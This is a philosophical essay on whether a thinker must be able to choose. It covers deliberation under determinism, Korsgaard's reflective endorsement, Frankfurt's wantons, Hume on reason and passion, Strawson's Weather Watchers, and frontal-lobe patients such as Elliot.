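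Kant seems to be right that the fatalist has to assume some freedom, but that freedom may be compatible with determinism. Someone who has noticed that 391 is 17 times 23 can't help concluding that it isn't prime, and that doesn't make her conclusion any worse. We would have more reason to worry if she could fully understand the multiplication and still go either way. Her reasoning would be spoiled if something unrelated to the numbers, such as a blow to the head, had convinced her that 391 isn't prime. Determinism implies that her belief has sufficient causes, but not that they are like the blow to the head. They may include her noticing the factors.

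Reath takes the review as evidence that, for Kant, freedom in judging consists mainly in following the relevant standards correctly. He thinks we can't understand a judgment *as rational* if we see it only as the effect of psychological laws, because that leaves out the person's grasp of why the conclusion follows. But he allows that causal processes may underlie the judgment, and that someone who knew enough about the person might even predict it. He is unsure whether a reasoner has to believe that her judgment is undetermined until she makes it.

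A person who denies free will can say which kind she is denying. In *Free Will*, Pereboom lists several senses of the term, including the ability to act on the basis of reasons. Someone who thinks determinism deprives us of alternatives can accept that we have this ability and can expect her readers to respond to her arguments.

Panagiotou, in a thesis defending libertarian free will, argues that reasons apply only to agents who have alternative possibilities. If a student could not have believed anything else, it seems odd to say that she ought to have. Reath mentions the reply that "could" may refer to a general ability. A student who writes that 17 times 23 is 381 ought to have written 391, and she could have, in the sense that she knows how to multiply. Her teacher can say so without knowing whether the state of her brain at the time left the right answer open. If this ordinary sense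 of "could" is enough for mistakes in arithmetic, it is probably enough for mistakes about free will, and then a fatalist can argue without contradicting herself.

### Can a determinist deliberate?

A woman who believes that the past and the laws of nature have already fixed what she will wear today still has to think it over and decide. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, all sides in the free will debate accept that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom, but they disagree about exactly what a deliberator has to believe.

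Peter van Inwagen holds that anyone who deliberates between two actions shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do either. If she also believes that determinism leaves her only one possible action, her beliefs are inconsistent. Levy (2006) summarises the charge in *Determinist deliberations* as being that determinists profess one belief but show the opposite one whenever they deliberate.

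An obvious reply is that "can" here only expresses ignorance. The woman doesn't know all the causes at work on her, so for all she knows she may put on the blue shirt or the white one. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, discusses an example from van Inwagen that challenges this reply. A man in a room with two doors believes that one of them is locked, but he doesn't know which. For all he knows he may leave by either, yet it seems that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Dana Nelkin comments that he can still deliberate about which handle to try, but that is a different question. If determinism rules out every option except one, determinists seem always to be in this man's position.

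Pereboom's answer, which Caruso adopts, is that a rational deliberator has to meet two conditions. Put roughly, they are:

- **Openness.** She isn't certain which option she will take, and she doesn't believe that anything she regards as settled rules one of them out.
- **Efficacy.** She believes of each option that if deliberating led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would take it for that reason.

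The man in the room meets the openness condition but fails the efficacy condition, because he knows that if he judged the locked door best, he would stay where he was. The woman at the wardrobe meets both. She believes that if she judged the blue shirt best, she would put it on, and this is true even if her past guarantees that she won't judge it best.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) argues that Pereboom still can't explain why it is irrational to deliberate in one kind of case and rational in the other. But the two people's situations do seem to differ, because the lock can make the man's decision useless, while the causes that determine what the woman wears work through her decision. Tenenbaum similarly argues that most people can't deliberate about whether to win the New York Marathon, because nothing they choose will bring that about. This shows that deliberators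 must suppose their choices are effective, but it doesn't show that they must suppose their choices are free.

Caruso also argues from his own experience. He spent part of one morning rationally deliberating about what to wear while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions, and he says he is more certain of this than of any philosophical argument to the contrary. His memory is good evidence that he deliberated, but weaker evidence that his beliefs were consistent while he did so, which is what van Inwagen disputes.

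Cohen (2020), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, gives a harder case, which Caruso describes in detail. Betty can press one button to receive $1,000 or another to send the money to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which she will press, and that while she deliberates they will make her slightly more or less selfish, depending on the result. She doesn't know the result. Cohen thinks that Betty meets all of Pereboom's conditions but can't rationally deliberate, any more than a man watching billiards on television can deliberate about which ball to let drop. Cohen argues that if Betty can't deliberate, neither can someone who believes that ordinary causes determine their decision.

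Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate. She presses a button because of what she decides, whereas nothing the television viewer decides will affect the balls. This is a good answer to the comparison with billiards. Betty's case may still seem worse than that of the woman at the wardrobe, perhaps because Betty expects someone to tamper with the process she is relying on. Her situation is not normal, and she meets the efficacy condition only because it is about what would happen under normal conditions.

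Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, thinks that this debate has asked the wrong question. A determinist who is also a compatibilist may believe that she has real alternatives, and then she can deliberate without difficulty, even if compatibilism is false. But Chevarie-Cossette argues that someone who believes she *never* has real alternatives can't deliberate entirely rationally, because the aim of deliberating is to decide, and nobody can rationally decide to do what she believes she can't do. It would be absurd, for example, to plan to swim this afternoon while believing that you can't. Suppose Skye is wondering whether to run or swim, and believes that one of these is impossible for her but doesn't know which. If she decides to run, then for at least a moment she has decided on something that, as far as she can tell, may well be impossible.

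Skye can usually fix this by predicting that she will do what she has decided to do, and inferring that she can. But suppose she decides to visit her mother in two weeks and suspects that she won't go. Someone who believes in alternatives could keep to his decision despite the same suspicion, because he would still think that he can go. Skye has to suspect that she can't, and Chevarie-Cossette thinks this makes it irrational for her to keep to her decision.

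This is the best argument on van Inwagen's side, but Skye has an answer. When there is no water in the pool, deciding to swim is pointless because it won't lead to any swimming. When Skye suspects she can't visit her mother, she means only that something will probably lead her not to go. Deciding to go and buying the train ticket may still make her much more likely to go.

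## Does being aware of oneself add a power to choose?

Kant's perfect calculator could reason at length and still always follow its strongest incentives. Perhaps people don't have to, because they can also think about themselves. The most famous example of such thinking is René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", usually called the cogito after its Latin version.

### What the cogito proves

In the *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes supposes that a powerful demon is deceiving him about the sky, his own hands and even simple sums. The demon can't deceive him about whether he exists, because he must exist to be deceived, so he is right whenever he thinks that he exists.

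This doesn't prove that he has a body, that he existed yesterday, or that he will exist once he stops thinking. Georg Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist, suggested that Descartes was entitled only to "there is thinking", much as we say "it is raining" without supposing that anyone rains. Even if we give Descartes his "I", he has learned that it exists but almost nothing about what it can do, just as a patient who wakes from surgery and thinks "I'm still here" doesn't yet know whether she can move her legs.

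Descartes believed that a thinking thing has a will. He lists willing and refusing among its activities, along with doubting and understanding, but he found them by examining himself and did not derive them from the cogito. He came closer to an argument in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), where he says that in trying to doubt everything he noticed he was free to withhold belief from whatever was uncertain.

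Descartes's demon is a problem for this argument. Descartes may be certain that he is withholding belief, since he is doing it at that moment. But to be free in the way he means, he must also have been able to believe, and he can't observe that ability in his present thought. A demon that can mislead him about two plus three could presumably make him doubt and also give him the impression that doubting was up to him.

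The cogito is also an odd example of choice, because nobody can understand it and reject it. Descartes says that he could not help judging that he existed, since "a great light in the intellect" produced a great inclination in his will. He thought he was freer because he was not indifferent, while Scotus would have said that Descartes's intellect was acting as a natural power, like fire burning straw. On either account, Descartes could not have concluded that he did not exist.

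### Korsgaard on stepping back

People are also aware of their own impulses, and this kind of self-awareness looks more promising. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) argues that it forces people to look for reasons.

Suppose Nadia gets a rude message from her sister and starts typing something worse. A dog would just growl back. According to Korsgaard, an animal's attention is fixed on the world, and "its desires are its will". Nadia can turn her attention to her anger, which gives her some distance from it, so that it no longer dominates her. She then has to decide whether to act on it, a problem the dog never has. Noticing how angry she is won't solve this problem, because she wants to know whether her anger is a good reason to send the message. As long as she keeps reflecting, she can't go on until she finds a reason to send it or not to.

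On this view, Nadia has a reason to act on her impulse if it survives her scrutiny. She asks whether she could endorse acting on such impulses as a general principle. Her answer depends on what Korsgaard calls her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. If Nadia thinks of herself as a loyal sister, she may be unable to endorse sending the message. If she does endorse it, she has made the impulse her own. Brown (2013), in *Reasons and Reflective Endorsement in Christine Korsgaard's The Sources of Normativity*, quotes Korsgaard's statement in the published book that although we may do what desire bids us, "we do it freely".

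Nadia doesn't need to know her own mind perfectly for any of this. Korsgaard thinks our knowledge of our own mental states is no more certain than our knowledge of anything else. Nadia may also conclude that she ought to delete the message and then send it anyway. Korsgaard explains this with a distinction between power and authority, which she takes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. Nadia's conclusion didn't have the power to stop her, but it still has authority over her, in the sense that she will think she should have followed it and will probably feel guilty.

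That admission is sensible, but it makes it harder to say what Nadia has gained. If self-awareness gives her only authority over her anger, she may know what she ought to do and be unable to do it. For it to give her power too, noticing an impulse must weaken it, and it doesn't always. A swimmer on a high diving board can know that she is afraid, and judge that her fear is silly, without becoming any less afraid.

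A reason is also probably not the only thing that can settle the matter. Nadia could get bored with reflecting and press "send". But Smith (2005), in *Willing and Normativity*, a blog post defending Korsgaard, quotes her argument that nobody can will anything without some principle. On this argument, if Nadia went along with each impulse as it came, without even the principle of following her strongest desire, nothing would distinguish her from her impulses. She would be "a mere conglomeration" of them and would have no will.

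A commenter on Smith's post asks why a person couldn't be a conglomeration of impulses, or of impulses and some other things. In the commenter's example, someone at a party sees a dessert, wants that dessert, believes that walking over to it will get it, and goes. She doesn't consider what she would do about other desserts. Correcting a spelling mistake is much the same. The commenter's description seems right about most of what people do. Korsgaard's argument is more convincing about people who have stopped to ask themselves what to do, but then it applies to them only while they reflect, and the dessert eater may still have chosen her dessert without reflecting.

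### Sartre's missing friend

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre claimed that consciousness is itself freedom, not just a source of it, because a conscious being can conceive of what is not the case.

In Sartre's example, he has arranged to meet Pierre in a café, and Pierre isn't there. The café is full of people, tables, mirrors and smoke, but none of these things is Pierre's absence. Sartre notices the absence only because he came expecting to see Pierre. He thought deliberate action depends on the same ability to think of what isn't there. A worker's hardships seem to him a reason to revolt only once he has imagined a better life. Sartre concluded that no existing state of affairs can by itself move anyone to act.

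Sartre also applied this to a person's own past. In his example, a gambler has sincerely resolved never to play again. When he next approaches the table, he sees that the resolution is only a fact about what he decided yesterday, and that it can't stop him. He has to make it again. Sartre called the feeling that comes with this discovery anguish.

Sartre was probably right that nobody can choose between options without thinking of something that isn't the case. Even selection requires a process to represent several options, at most one of which will come about. But even if hardship leads to revolt only through the worker's imagination, his idea of a better life may itself have causes, such as a pamphlet or a cousin who emigrated and writes home about his wages.

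Imagining an action doesn't bring the ability to perform it. Someone with a paralysed leg can imagine standing up. Sartre accepted something like this point, writing that a prisoner isn't always free to leave prison but is always free to try to escape. But trying is more than imagining, so he needs a separate argument that everyone who can imagine escaping can also try. The gambler has learned that his resolution doesn't guarantee that he will stay away from the table, but for all he has learned, his craving may still guarantee that he will gamble.

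Sartre also held that people choose the basic projects that guide their other choices, which brings him close to claiming ultimate authorship. But he thought no earlier reason could guide the choice of a basic project, so it would look more like picking than reasoned choice.

### Why not just watch?

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, his commentary on Korsgaard's lectures, Thomas Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything at all, "instead of remaining a passive observer" of what the non-reflective self believes and does. Why couldn't Nadia just watch herself type the message, as she might watch a neighbour gardening?

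Nagel's own answer is that the reflective self is the same person as the one who was acting. Nadia is still the person who was typing, but she now knows something new about herself. She will either endorse what she does next or not, even if it is what she was about to do anyway. If she lets herself go on typing, she has at least permitted it.

But people can permit only what they could have prevented. A passenger who thinks the bus driver has chosen a bad route doesn't permit him to take it, however closely she follows on the map. Someone who feels a sneeze coming during a funeral may disapprove of it but sneeze anyway. Nagel himself observes that we can't decide whether to be mortal, although we may have to decide how to feel about it. He says that we face a choice only about beliefs, acts and intentions. Nadia's typing, unlike her mortality, belongs with these, presumably because what she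 concludes about her typing can affect whether she continues. If so, the answer to Nagel's question depends on Nadia already being able to control what she types, and being aware of it lets her see where she might use that control.

Korsgaard's *Reply* (1996) to her commentators, which she says takes up only a few of their points, does not list the possibility of just watching among its five topics. It begins with why we must will in accordance with a universal law, which is close to another of Nagel's questions. She may come closest to answering the question about just watching in a later lecture, *The Activity of Reason* (Korsgaard, 2009). There she suggests that animals perceive things as to-be-eaten or to-be-avoided, so their perceptions already direct their actions. People interrupt this process when they become aware that a perception is inclining them to act, and they then have to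 endorse the inclination before they can act on it. What would have caused the action now seems to them to be a consideration in its favour.

On this account, Nadia can't just watch her non-reflective self, because that self has stopped typing and is waiting for her. Korsgaard therefore says that reflective distance makes it possible and necessary for people to control what they do. In an earlier paper, she argued that people also need to settle their internal disagreements because they have only one body. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about where to go and sent separate orders to your limbs, you wouldn't get anywhere. Similarly, Nadia can't both send the message and not send it.

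This is a good answer when noticing an impulse interrupts it, but sometimes noticing doesn't. A man may notice halfway through a packet of biscuits that he is no longer enjoying them, and eat another anyway. He could probably stop, so we may still want to say that he chose to continue, but he didn't have to endorse anything to reach for the next biscuit. Whether self-awareness interrupts an action seems to depend on how a particular creature works, and we can't find that out by thinking about what self-awareness is.

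Korsgaard might say that this misses her point, because she is describing deliberation from the point of view of the person deliberating. She grants that an outside observer may see only the strongest desire determine what the person does. But to the person herself, it is as if there were something over and above all her desires that chooses which one to act on. Korsgaard adds that this is a fact about what reflection is like, and that it doesn't prove a metaphysical self exists.

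It may be hard to keep these two points of view apart. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues against the idea, inherited from Kant, that we predict and decide from separate standpoints and that combining them is illegitimate. Other discussions concentrate on people who predict that they will fail to do what they should, but the paper starts with people who predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Nadia, for example, may have written and deleted a dozen such messages over the years. She can know that she will delete this one too, and still decide to delete it because it is cruel. If she can combine what she knows about herself with her decision in this way, she can also ask, while she is deciding, whether there is anything over and above her desires.

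### Spinoza's stone

Baruch Spinoza thought that people's impression of their own freedom was very weak evidence that they were free. In a letter of 1674, he asks his correspondent to imagine that a thrown stone becomes able to think in mid-flight and knows that it is striving as hard as it can to keep moving. Since it is aware only of its striving, it will believe that it is completely free and keeps moving only because it wants to. Spinoza says that everybody boasts of this same freedom, because people are conscious of their desires but ignorant of what caused them. A baby thinks that it freely wants milk, and a drunk thinks that he is freely saying things he will later wish he had kept to himself.

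To meet the objection that the stone isn't much like a person because it never asks itself whether it ought to keep flying, we can imagine that it does ask. Suppose it steps back from its desire to fly, considers whether flying is worthwhile for a stone, decides that it is, and flies on. It has now experienced everything Korsgaard says deliberation is like from the inside. It would probably feel freer than before, but its deliberation would have made no difference to where it lands.

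A better reply is that Nadia's conclusions affect what she does. If she decides that the message is cruel, she will often delete it, whereas the stone would have carried on along the same curve even if it had decided that flying was a waste of time. The stone differs in the same way from the woman at the wardrobe, who can deliberate because her decision affects which shirt she puts on. But we know that Nadia's conclusions affect her actions because we have compared the two on many occasions. We could not have learned it from her feeling of being in charge while she reflects, because the stone has that feeling too.

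Spinoza's drunk is a harder case than his stone. The drunk's thoughts do affect what he says, and he may have considered whether to say it. But he doesn't know what the wine has done to his judgment, and judging his own desires won't help him much if the wine has also affected how he judges them.

### The addict who doesn't care

Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires might explain what self-awareness adds without relying on how freedom feels. The theory depends on a distinction between second-order desires and second-order volitions, which he illustrates with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor wants to desire the drug because he thinks that knowing what the craving is like would help him understand his patients. He has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want to take the drug.

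Frankfurt then compares the unwilling addict with a wanton whose craving is equally strong. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own, even though the craving was his. The wanton may also want to spend the money on rent, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on, so taking the drug is not a defeat for him.

According to Frankfurt, a person has freedom of the will when she can have the will she wants. The unwilling addict lacks it because he is stuck with a will he rejects. The wanton also lacks it, because he doesn't want any particular will. In Pomona College's summary of his essay, Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and young children, along with some adults, as wantons.

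The wanton addict can reason well. He can compare dealers, save up, and decide against a cheap supplier because the last batch made him ill. We can also suppose he knows himself very well. He knows he will be shaking by six o'clock, so he buys at five. He knows he lies to his brother when he is short of money, so he prepares the lie. He thinks about his own desires all day, and accurately, but he has never asked whether they are desires to live by. If this man is possible, being good at thinking about oneself isn't enough for reflective choice, because he would also have to care about what he finds.

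Korsgaard denies that a person can be a wanton, though she thinks a person can behave like one. Someone who is conscious of his desires has to act on a reason, so if he always does what he most wants at the moment, he must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason. That commits him to a principle, and this commitment is itself a second-order volition.

This seems too quick. Some people have a policy of never locking the back door, perhaps because they trust their neighbours. Others never lock it because it hasn't occurred to them. Only the first group would have to give up a policy to start locking it. Similarly, an addict who believes in living for the moment has taken a position on his craving, while the wanton hasn't. Korsgaard would have to show that nobody can notice a desire without taking a position on it, but her description of stepping back assumes this.

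Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted to be addicted and would want the craving back if it faded. Frankfurt says that this man takes the drug freely and of his own free will, but that his will isn't free because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about it. The man endorses his motive but can't revise it, so endorsement isn't enough for reflective choice.

### Who checks the checker?

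If a desire isn't really mine until I endorse it, what makes the endorsement mine? In the notes from Pomona College, the question is why we should stop at the second order, when there could also be third- and fourth-order volitions. Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" that second-order volitions are just more desires. If the unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to stay clean, and wants his wish to stay clean to prevail, he has a third desire, but we haven't explained why it is more truly his than the other two. He might be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails.

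Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that no question about higher-order desires remains. In a later essay he compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures may add it up again to be safe, but at some point she stops. Stopping need not be arbitrary, because she may be confident that she would get the same answer however many times she checked.

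This explains how reflection can end without an infinite series of volitions. But conditioning may produce a person's confidence, just as Pettit and Smith said it may produce second-order desires. A woman whose parents taught her that ambition is unseemly may want to be rid of her ambition, and may be sure that more thought wouldn't change her mind. She might be sure only because they taught her so thoroughly.

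In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith raises this kind of objection against the whole tradition. He thinks philosophers have expected reflection to solve problems that it can't. They notice that unreflective beliefs and desires may be unreliable, or may merely happen to us, and conclude that we need to examine them. But the thoughts we use to examine them are psychological states too, so they may also be unreliable, and they happen to us in the same way. If we need to scrutinise a first-order belief before we can trust it or count it as our own, then we should also need to scrutinise the thoughts we use to do so, and we could never finish. If we don't need to scrutinise those thoughts, it isn't clear why we needed to scrutinise the original belief.

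On this argument, Nadia's anger was caused, and so was her thought that the message would be cruel. Perhaps she had that thought because she remembered her sister crying at Christmas, and she didn't choose to remember it. Kornblith thinks we give second-order thought almost magical powers if we imagine the anger as a force pushing at Nadia and the reflection as Nadia herself, standing apart from the forces and deciding between them. He also doubts that reflection is as reliable as it feels, partly because people in some experiments confidently misreport why they acted.

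Korsgaard has a partial answer. She thinks that reasons and causes have something in common, since a reason for acting is a ground of action that the person has endorsed, and she doesn't say that endorsing an impulse is an uncaused event. Her main claim is that Nadia has to treat the thought that the message would be cruel as a reason, which she can accept or reject, and that she can't do this while regarding the thought only as a product of her brain. Kornblith can accept that deliberating is like this and still say that Nadia's way of looking at the thought doesn't change how it moves her. If Korsgaard only wants to describe how deliberators must see themselves, the two may not disagree much, but then she hasn't shown that reflection gives people a power over their impulses that other thinking couldn't.

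It is also unclear whether reasoned choice needs reflection. Frank Hofmann has argued that one can respond to reasons without reflecting on them. A shopper looking for the quickest queue sees that the people in the shorter one have full trolleys, so she joins the longer one, where everybody is carrying a basket. She has weighed considerations on both sides, and would have chosen differently if the trolleys had been empty. These considerations are all about the queues, and she doesn't need to think about her desire to get home or her belief that full trolleys take longer.

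Korsgaard could answer that the shopper is responding to grounds that become reasons only when she endorses them. That is a coherent way to use the word "reason". But the shopper can correct her mistakes without endorsing anything, and that is much of what reasons are supposed to help people do. If she sees the cashier at the end of her queue closing the till, she will move to another queue.

### A longer list of things to revise

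If Kornblith and Hofmann are right, as I think they largely are, reflection doesn't add a new kind of cause to what people do. That wouldn't bother Frankfurt, who dismissed the theory, defended by Roderick Chisholm, that a free agent brings about events that nothing else causes. According to the summary from Pomona College, he remarked that a rabbit might be able to do that too, and that nobody has any reason to care about being able to interrupt the natural order.

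Reflection does allow people to revise more of their behaviour, and in more ways. The shopper can correct her view of the queues when she learns something new about them. If she also knows that she always underestimates how long things take, she can correct for that in supermarkets, at airports and when she promises to finish a piece of work. Someone who knows that he can't resist biscuits can stop buying them. Someone who discovers that she wants a promotion mainly to annoy a former colleague may want it less. The last three corrections require self-knowledge, because the mistakes were in how these people responded to the world around them.

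These corrections can also fail or do harm. A person lying awake may keep herself awake by checking whether she is falling asleep. A person who examines one of her prejudices may think of new arguments for it and hold it more firmly. Whether reflection improves someone's choices depends on what she notices about herself, how accurate her observations are, and whether they affect what she does.

Spinoza's stone would land in the same place even if it learned that somebody had thrown it, though it would have to stop believing that it was free. But if Nadia learns that she is angry mostly because she skipped lunch, she can eat before she answers her sister, and her message may be different. Her discovery and her decision to eat both still have causes.

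## Can there be a mind that thinks but cannot choose?

A single thinker that could not choose would refute the claim that anything that can think can also choose. Anselm's angel wants only its own happiness, but it still compares ways of getting it and chooses the best, so it isn't a counterexample. A counterexample would have to reason well but never act on its conclusions. If David Hume was right about reason, such a being could exist.

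### Hume on reason and the will

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He concludes that reason can't conflict with passion, by which he means desires and emotions of every kind. This contradicts the common idea that the two fight for control of a person and that a good person lets reason win.

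His first argument divides reasoning into two kinds. One is like arithmetic. When a merchant adds up his accounts, the total affects what he does only because he wants to pay what he owes. The other is about causes and effects, and its conclusions also affect only people who want something, such as Aristotle's doctor, who wants to bring down a patient's fever.

Hume's second argument is that a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything. Someone's anger can't be false any more than her height can. So reason can't contradict a passion, but it can show that the passion rests on a mistake, as when a man wants a pear and then finds out that it is made of wax. Hume concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

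Suppose, then, that a being has reason but no passions. It knows that the man in the bed has a fever, that the drug would lower it and that the drug is on the table, but it does not act. Even with no desire to reason, it could presumably still make most inferences about causes, since Hume thought these were habit. Someone who has always felt heat near flames expects heat when he sees a flame, whether or not he wants to. But the being might not get through a long proof, since Hume thought that took curiosity, which is a passion.

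Rationalists reply that some beliefs do move people, namely beliefs about what they have reason to do. Suppose a landlady learns that her tenant's boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. She judges that she has an overwhelming reason to ring him, and this judgment makes her want to. If she sincerely said she had such a reason but felt no inclination to ring, we would think something had gone wrong with her. A follower of Hume will say that she must already have cared about her tenant, or about staying out of court. Hume thought people often mistake calm passions like these for reason because these passions cause so little disturbance. It is hard to see what observation would settle this dispute, since we can always credit a person with whatever desire would explain what she did.

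Even if the rationalist is right about the landlady, a being that thinks only about prime numbers has no beliefs about what it ought to do. Many rationalists also say that such beliefs move people only to the extent that those people are rational, and admit that depression or exhaustion can leave a person unmoved. So they too can allow for a thinker that concludes it ought to act and then doesn't.

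### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality*, Strawson (1995) describes the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures that never act. They stand rooted to the surface of their planet and care passionately about the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. But they have no muscles or anything like them, and they aren't disposed to behave in one way rather than another. A Watcher might see clouds building in the west, feel the wind coming from there, conclude that it will rain by evening, and hope to be wrong.

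This is easy to imagine, but perhaps only because we are imagining a paralysed person. A paralysed person's desires still dispose her to act, but her injury prevents it. If her nerves recovered, she would usually reach for an umbrella. No injury or other obstacle is holding back a Watcher's desires, so if somebody gave it arms, it would gain a new ability rather than recover an old one.

Many philosophers would therefore deny that the Watchers have beliefs and desires. On one common account, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe would bring it about, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if the belief were true. This account has some merit. If a Watcher has a strong feeling about sunshine, it is hard to say what makes the feeling hope rather than dread. With a human being, we could look at whether she goes outside.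 We might say that the Watcher is pleased when the sun comes out, but then we have to explain why that feeling counts as pleasure if it never makes the Watcher seek anything.

Strawson answers that pleasure is a matter of how it feels. He holds that conscious experience distinguishes the mental from everything else, and that recent philosophy has given behaviour far too much importance in explaining what minds are. People also have hopes they cannot act on, as when a woman hopes that her grandmother wasn't frightened when her ship sank in 1912. Opponents can answer that we recognise this as a hope only because the woman has many other desires that she does act on, and that a mind with only hopes it could not act on would be different.

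That seems a reasonable worry about the Watchers' desires, but less so about their reasoning. The belief that it will rain has roles other than producing action. The Watcher forms it because of the clouds, infers from it that the ground will be muddy, and gives it up when the sky clears. If this is enough for belief, the Watcher can reason without wanting anything. Someone could insist that belief also requires a disposition to act, which would make a thinker that can't act impossible, but only because of how she defines "belief". Her definition also wouldn't show that a thinker must be able to choose. The creature Kant imagined, which contemplates its own happiness while instinct controls its movements, does many things without choosing them for reasons.

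We shouldn't expect to find Weather Watchers anywhere. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection has no obvious way to favour one that never affects what its owner does. A young sea squirt swims around looking for a place to live, then attaches itself to a rock and reabsorbs much of its nervous system. Natural selection may explain why all the thinkers we know of can act, but it doesn't show that thinking requires acting.

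### A man who reasoned well and chose badly

Neurologists have described people who can think about their options as well as anyone but choose badly between them. The best known is EVR, a patient whose case Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported in 1985. He was a successful accountant of 35 when his personality changed and doctors found a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to the lower and inner parts of those lobes.

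*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) describes what happened next. He went back to work after three months, then quit to go into business with a former colleague whom their employer had fired, and lost all his savings. Several other employers fired him, usually because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, and he remarried and divorced again. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He wouldn't part with six broken fans, five broken television sets or three bags of empty orange juice cans. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) quotes a report that he could take hours to decide where to eat, because he discussed each restaurant's seating plan and menu first.

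Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ was 108 and his memory quotient was 140, on scales where the average is 100. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out the rule for sorting cards and notice when the examiner changes it. Patients with frontal damage often keep following the old rule, but he completed all six rounds in only 70 sorts.

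In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio (1994) calls the same man Elliot and reports five more tests by Jeffrey Saver about social life and morality.

| What Saver tested | Example | Elliot's result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of options | Someone breaks a spouse's flowerpot and wants to prevent a row | Normal |
| Considering consequences | A bank teller hands over too much money | Better than the comparison group |
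| Finding means to an end | A newcomer to a neighbourhood ends up with good friends there | Excellent |
| Predicting what will happen | Choosing the likeliest sequel to a cartoon | Normal |
| Moral reasoning | Whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life | Stage 4/5 on a five-stage scale |

Elliot's last score is high, since according to Damasio only about 11 percent of middle-class American men have gone beyond stage 4 by the age of 36. Yet at the end of one session, after listing many good options, Elliot smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

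Damasio thought Elliot's trouble was that he had almost stopped feeling anything. Elliot could describe his own ruin without distress, and he noticed that subjects that used to upset him no longer did. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposes that the brain normally links situations to the emotions that went with similar ones in the past, so some options seem bad before a person has finished thinking about them. Without these signals, he writes, options become "virtually equalized", and the person has to work through them all by logic. This proposal fits Hume's view, as well as Hoffmann and Michon's argument that something other than more reasoning has to end deliberation.

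But Elliot could choose. He married, invested and sorted cards, and he must eventually have chosen somewhere to eat. His case is evidence that someone can be very good at thinking about options but very bad at settling on one, which is a much weaker claim.

Even that claim is open to some doubt. Damasio points out that all Saver's tests except the last could be passed without making a choice. Elliot did have to pick a cartoon, but he was picking the right answer to a question, not deciding what to do. The tests were also verbal and hypothetical, and nobody in them responded to him. Eslinger and Damasio suggested in their original report that Elliot could recall, when asked, how people normally behave, but that this knowledge did not come to mind in real situations. If so, his thinking may have failed along with his choosing when he went into business with his disreputable partner.

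Later work on other patients with similar damage makes this more plausible. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 such patients with 23 healthy volunteers and 9 people whose damage was higher up, on the sides of the frontal lobes. Only the first group did worse than the volunteers at reading emotions from nonverbal cues. A man who can't tell from a partner's face that something is wrong will lack that premise, even if he reasons well from the others.

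Damasio's explanation also faces a problem. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes two results that are hard to reconcile. Patients with this damage were more willing than other people to approve of pushing a fat man into the path of a trolley to save several others, as we might expect if they felt less horror. But they also rejected more unfair offers in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses, apparently because unfairness provoked them more. According to the review, the patients were playing for real money in the game, but were only saying what ought to be done in the trolley case.

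Accounts of a single case can also differ considerably. In 1940, Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield described a patient whose frontal lobes had been crushed in an accident when he was 16. Damasio says that this man could not organise his future or hold down a job. Loring and Meador report that after Penfield removed about a third of the man's frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy, his IQ score rose from 83 to 94, he found work easily and managed his money, and six years later he was one of the most popular people in his village.

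### Patients who do nothing until someone asks

Damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, can take away people's drive to act while leaving their intellect intact. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who could move more or less normally and had normal intellectual abilities, but did almost nothing unless someone prompted them. Prompting relieved the inertia temporarily. In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellect. Brain scans of seven of them showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, so the damage had effects beyond the basal ganglia.

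Habib (2004) gives examples in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*. One young woman's parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village square for a short rest and found her still there after sunset. A university professor who used to start work at three in the morning would sit opposite his neurologist in silence until he was asked a question, which he answered briefly and well. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always replied that there had been "no idea, no question, no thought at all".

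Patients with auto-activation deficit both think and act when somebody prompts them. Without prompting they don't act, but they say that they don't think either, so they aren't clear examples of people who can think but can't choose. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) lists the feeling of an empty mind as a typical symptom. If anything, this suggests that thinking and acting are closely connected, since one injury can stop people from starting either. It doesn't show that thinking depends on choosing, though, because both may depend on whatever was injured. The only evidence that the patients' minds were empty is also their own reports, and they may have had thoughts that they didn't remember.

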